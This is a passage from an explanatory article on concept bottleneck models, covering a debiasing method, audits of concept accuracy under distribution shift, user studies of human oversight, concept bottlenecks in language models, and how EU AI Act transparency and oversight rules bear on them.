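3. Augment: images with low weights are more likely to be mixed with a picture of an unwanted concept, while their class label stays the same.

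For example, suppose half the images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real pairs but 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 0.25 / 0.475, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 10. After weighting, all four combinations of bird and background have the same total weight, so the background no longer predicts the class.

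Six computer science students marked concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns its concepts as image patches, and the post-hoc CBM used named concepts scored by CLIP. The models had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds (Waterbirds) or cats from dogs (MetaShift) in images whose backgrounds usually matched the class. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

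| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug did best in all four rows, but for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds its result had a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting without augmentation did slightly better. After ordinary retraining, that model relied on other background concepts, such as "bamboo", in place of the deleted ones. After CBDebug, its five strongest concepts for waterbirds were all names of bird features, including "duck-like body" and "orange wings".

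Those names describe the bird, but their scores did not change. For the post-hoc CBM, Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the final linear layer, so CBDebug changed how the scores determine the label and left g as it was. The better accuracy on waterbirds over land is good evidence that the model relies less on the background, but it does not show that the "orange wings" score comes from the wings.

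The method also depends on accurate names. The person will keep a score named "duck-like body" even if it responds to water, and delete one named "lake" even if it responds to the shape of the bird. After that deletion, the reweighting will discourage the model from using a legitimate feature. People who saw only names often disagreed about what to delete, with average agreement of 51% on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift. For PIP-Net, where they saw image patches, agreement was 98% and 82%. Pictures may have made the choice easier, as they do in prototype-grounded models, although the two models also had different concepts.

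Enouen and Galhotra also used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge the names. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the label and gender was the misleading cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. They warn that inaccurate feedback can undermine the gains, and that the method cannot handle a concept that is misleading for one class but relevant to another.

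### Will the model behave the same elsewhere?

A fixed f gives the same label for the same scores in every hospital. The question is whether g will go on giving the right scores. Suppose g's accuracy on a concept is a when correlated concepts agree and d when they disagree, and q is the share of images on which they disagree. Its overall accuracy is then

(1 − q) · a + q · d

Suppose one predictor has accuracy a = 98% on ordinary images and d = 30% on exceptions, while another has a = 95% and d = 93%. In a hospital where 5% of images are exceptions, their overall accuracies are 94.6% and 94.9%, so an ordinary test set would barely distinguish them. In a hospital where 30% are exceptions, the accuracies are 77.6% and 94.4%. An auditor who measures a and d separately can forecast this difference before anyone deploys the model in the second hospital.

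The forecast assumes that a and d stay the same, but a new scanner or a different group of patients may change them. The auditor therefore also needs labelled examples from the new setting, with accuracy reported for each concept. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a shift with a CBM that recommends moves in blackjack. Trained and tested on standard cards, the model predicted 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of moves correctly. For a model trained on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design, average concept accuracy was 96.4%, about three points lower, but move accuracy was only 81.3%, more than 17 points lower.

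### What an audit should report

The table summarises what each question requires.

| Question | What f can answer alone | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why this decision? | How much each score contributed | Accuracy where correlated concepts disagree; occlusion with control masks |
| Does it use a forbidden attribute? | Whether a score with that name directly affects the label | Probes for bypass; responses when only the attribute changes |
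| Will it behave the same elsewhere? | That equal scores will give equal labels | Accuracy where correlated concepts disagree; labelled data from the new setting |

Saralajew and colleagues recommend reporting four things alongside a model's label accuracy:

- the label accuracy of a probe on the frozen concept scores, and the resulting bypass gap;
- for models with internal concept vectors, how much information about the label those vectors contain;
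- the label accuracy that the recorded concepts support on their own, as a reference band;
- for models with spatial concept maps, checks of location or occlusion against annotated parts.

This list is a good minimum for finding out where accuracy comes from on one dataset. Occlusion is also worth reporting for models without such maps, since Saralajew and colleagues used it on a CEM, which has none. The list does not cover forbidden attributes or new settings, so an auditor asking about those needs the other tests in the table. None of these measures requires access to g's weights, but several require concept labels for individual images, which the organisation being audited may not have.

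### Do people notice when the model is wrong?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone, to see the model's label, to see its label and six concepts, or to see both and be able to change the concepts. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

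| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Most of the benefit came from the model's label. The concepts added a few points, but the overall difference from the label alone was not statistically significant in either experiment. However, when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

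The results for sparrows were less encouraging. When the model was wrong, people who could see and edit its concepts were right 60% of the time. Judging by the overall figures, people working alone were right about 69% of the time on the same birds, although the experiment was too small to establish this difference. Seeing the concepts therefore did not clearly help people catch the model's mistakes.

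On the sparrows, people who could edit the concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, where it was harder to say whether a concept such as "time pressure" was present, they changed 22% and 9%. They could evidently recognise errors, but they left most errors uncorrected, and about a third of the people never changed anything. Those who edited the sparrow concepts were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label. The editors may have been more motivated, but the paper reports that leaving out the non-editors made no difference in the email experiment.

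Furby and colleagues studied 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who used a CBM with 22 concepts to tell melanoma from a harmless growth. The model labeled 70% of the images correctly. Participants agreed with its label 81.8% of the time when they changed no concept scores, and with its original label 65.6% of the time when they changed some. Furby and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the model too much unless they interacted with it.

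The figures don't show that changing concept scores affected doctors' trust in the model. Doctors may have changed scores mainly on images where they already doubted the model's label, which would lower agreement even if the changes had no effect on trust. Agreement can also exceed the model's accuracy when a doctor independently makes the same mistakes, for instance because some images are hard for everyone. Participants who changed scores were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, so there was no sign that changing scores improved their diagnoses. The study had no group without the model, so it cannot show whether the model helped.

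In a study of 104 people playing blackjack, those who changed concept scores agreed with the model more often (86.7% against 77.1%) but did not choose significantly better moves. Just seeing the concepts did improve moves compared with seeing only the recommendation. But each group had only about 13 people, and participants had to set yes-or-no concepts with a sliding scale, which may have confused them.

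These experiments tested whether people notice a wrong label or a wrong concept. People are much less likely to notice that a correct score comes from the wrong evidence, because the screen shows the same score whichever evidence the model used. In the sparrow experiment, the model could have inferred "striped chest" from the head, and a participant who checked the chest would have found nothing to correct. Better interfaces or more attentive users won't solve this unless the overseer also receives the results of tests on g.

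### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Researchers have built concept bottlenecks into language models, where an auditor might use them to find out why a model flagged a comment as toxic or produced a harmful answer. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes one version for classifying text and another for generating it.

For classification, ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A model that measures the similarity of sentences then scores every text against every concept. Sun and colleagues "correct" these scores with the class label. The training target for concept i in text x is

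target = Sᵢ(x) if Sᵢ(x) is positive and concept i belongs to the class of x; otherwise 0

where Sᵢ(x) is the similarity score. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average over four datasets, up to the level of ordinary fine-tuned models. But it also puts the class into the concept labels. A negative review that praises the food gets a target of 0 for "amazing flavors", because that concept belongs to the positive class. As with CUB's class-level labels, the easiest way to match such targets may be to recognise the class first.

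People rated how well each concept name described the texts that scored highest for it. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for an alternative method. As with label-free image models, this test covers only the highest-scoring examples, and a concept score that mainly tracked a review's sentiment could also get high ratings on those.

Sun and colleagues also removed the concept "overpriced", which changed the predictions for 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about high prices. This is useful evidence that the concept's name fits, but the paper does not report how common such complaints were among negative reviews whose prediction did not change. The test also does not show that the edited model ignores prices, since other concept scores may still respond to them.

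The version that generates text needs far more information than a list of concepts can hold, so Sun and colleagues added a second layer of unlabelled units as a deliberate bypass around the concepts. To keep concept information out of the bypass, they trained a linear classifier to find the concepts in these units, while training the units to make the classifier fail. They then set one concept, such as "sports", to a high value and checked whether the generated text matched. On news topics, it matched 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the adversarial training. This gives an overseer a way to control the output. However, the test shows how a concept unit affects the output, not what normally activates the unit. A more flexible classifier might also still find concept information in the bypass.

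One concept bottleneck chatbot, built as a safety example, has one unit for harmless requests, one for harmful requests, and two that steer the reply. It recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy on test data. But a detector of alarming words could also be very accurate on ordinary test data, so an auditor would still want to know how the chatbot responds to a harmful request in polite language or a harmless question about a violent film.

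*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches small modules to several layers of a language model. Each module turns its layer's activations into concept values, and the label predictor uses only those values. The concepts are unnamed until after training, when language models propose names based on the phrases and examples that activate each concept most strongly. This avoids training the concepts on doubtful labels, but there may be no accurate name for what a concept responds to.

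To test whether the label predictor uses the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues removed the ten that most supported a label and compared the effect with removing ten at random. For toxic comments, removing the top ten lowered the predicted probability by 0.347, while removing random ones lowered it by 0.003. Such a gap is mostly to be expected, because they rank concepts by their contribution to the label, so removing the largest contributions has to matter more than removing random ones. On an emotion-recognition task, models trained without any of the losses meant to make concepts easier to interpret had gaps at least as large. Ranjbar and colleagues rightly say that the test shows that the predictor relies on the concepts but doesn't show that the concepts have clear meanings.

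In another test, closer to what an auditor needs, they changed the identity group mentioned in a comment and measured the change in the toxicity score before the sigmoid. The average change was 0.448, enough to move a probability from 50% to 61%. The model was therefore still sensitive to identity despite its concept bottleneck. They then trained multipliers for the concept values to reduce this sensitivity, leaving the rest of the network unchanged apart from a small adjustment to each label's threshold. The average change fell to 0.236, but the F1 score for toxicity also fell, from 0.708 to 0.698, and one measure of calibration got worse.

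An auditor can use this test to learn about a forbidden attribute without relying on any concept name. To test the concepts themselves, the auditor would have to rewrite one phrase at a time. The value of a concept named "direct insult" should fall when the auditor removes the insult and stay the same when the auditor changes only the group mentioned. Neither the ablations nor the steering experiments establish that the concepts respond this way.

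### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that already need third-party approval. The Act does not require interpretable models or set a minimum for concept accuracy.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too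 much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Under the Act as adopted, the requirements in Articles 13 to 15 apply to most listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers can find the dates in force in the amended text.

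A CBM could help a provider meet several of these requirements. Its label predictor can show exactly how the scores led to the output, and an overseer can question a decision by editing the scores. Concept accuracy could be one of the declared measures, but on its own it would be poor evidence that an overseer can interpret the scores correctly, because it does not show when a score follows a proxy. For example, a radiologist who knows only that a model's concepts are 97% accurate cannot tell which "bone spur" scores need a second look. If the radiologist also knows that the score is right only half the time when the joint space is normal, they can check those x-rays first.
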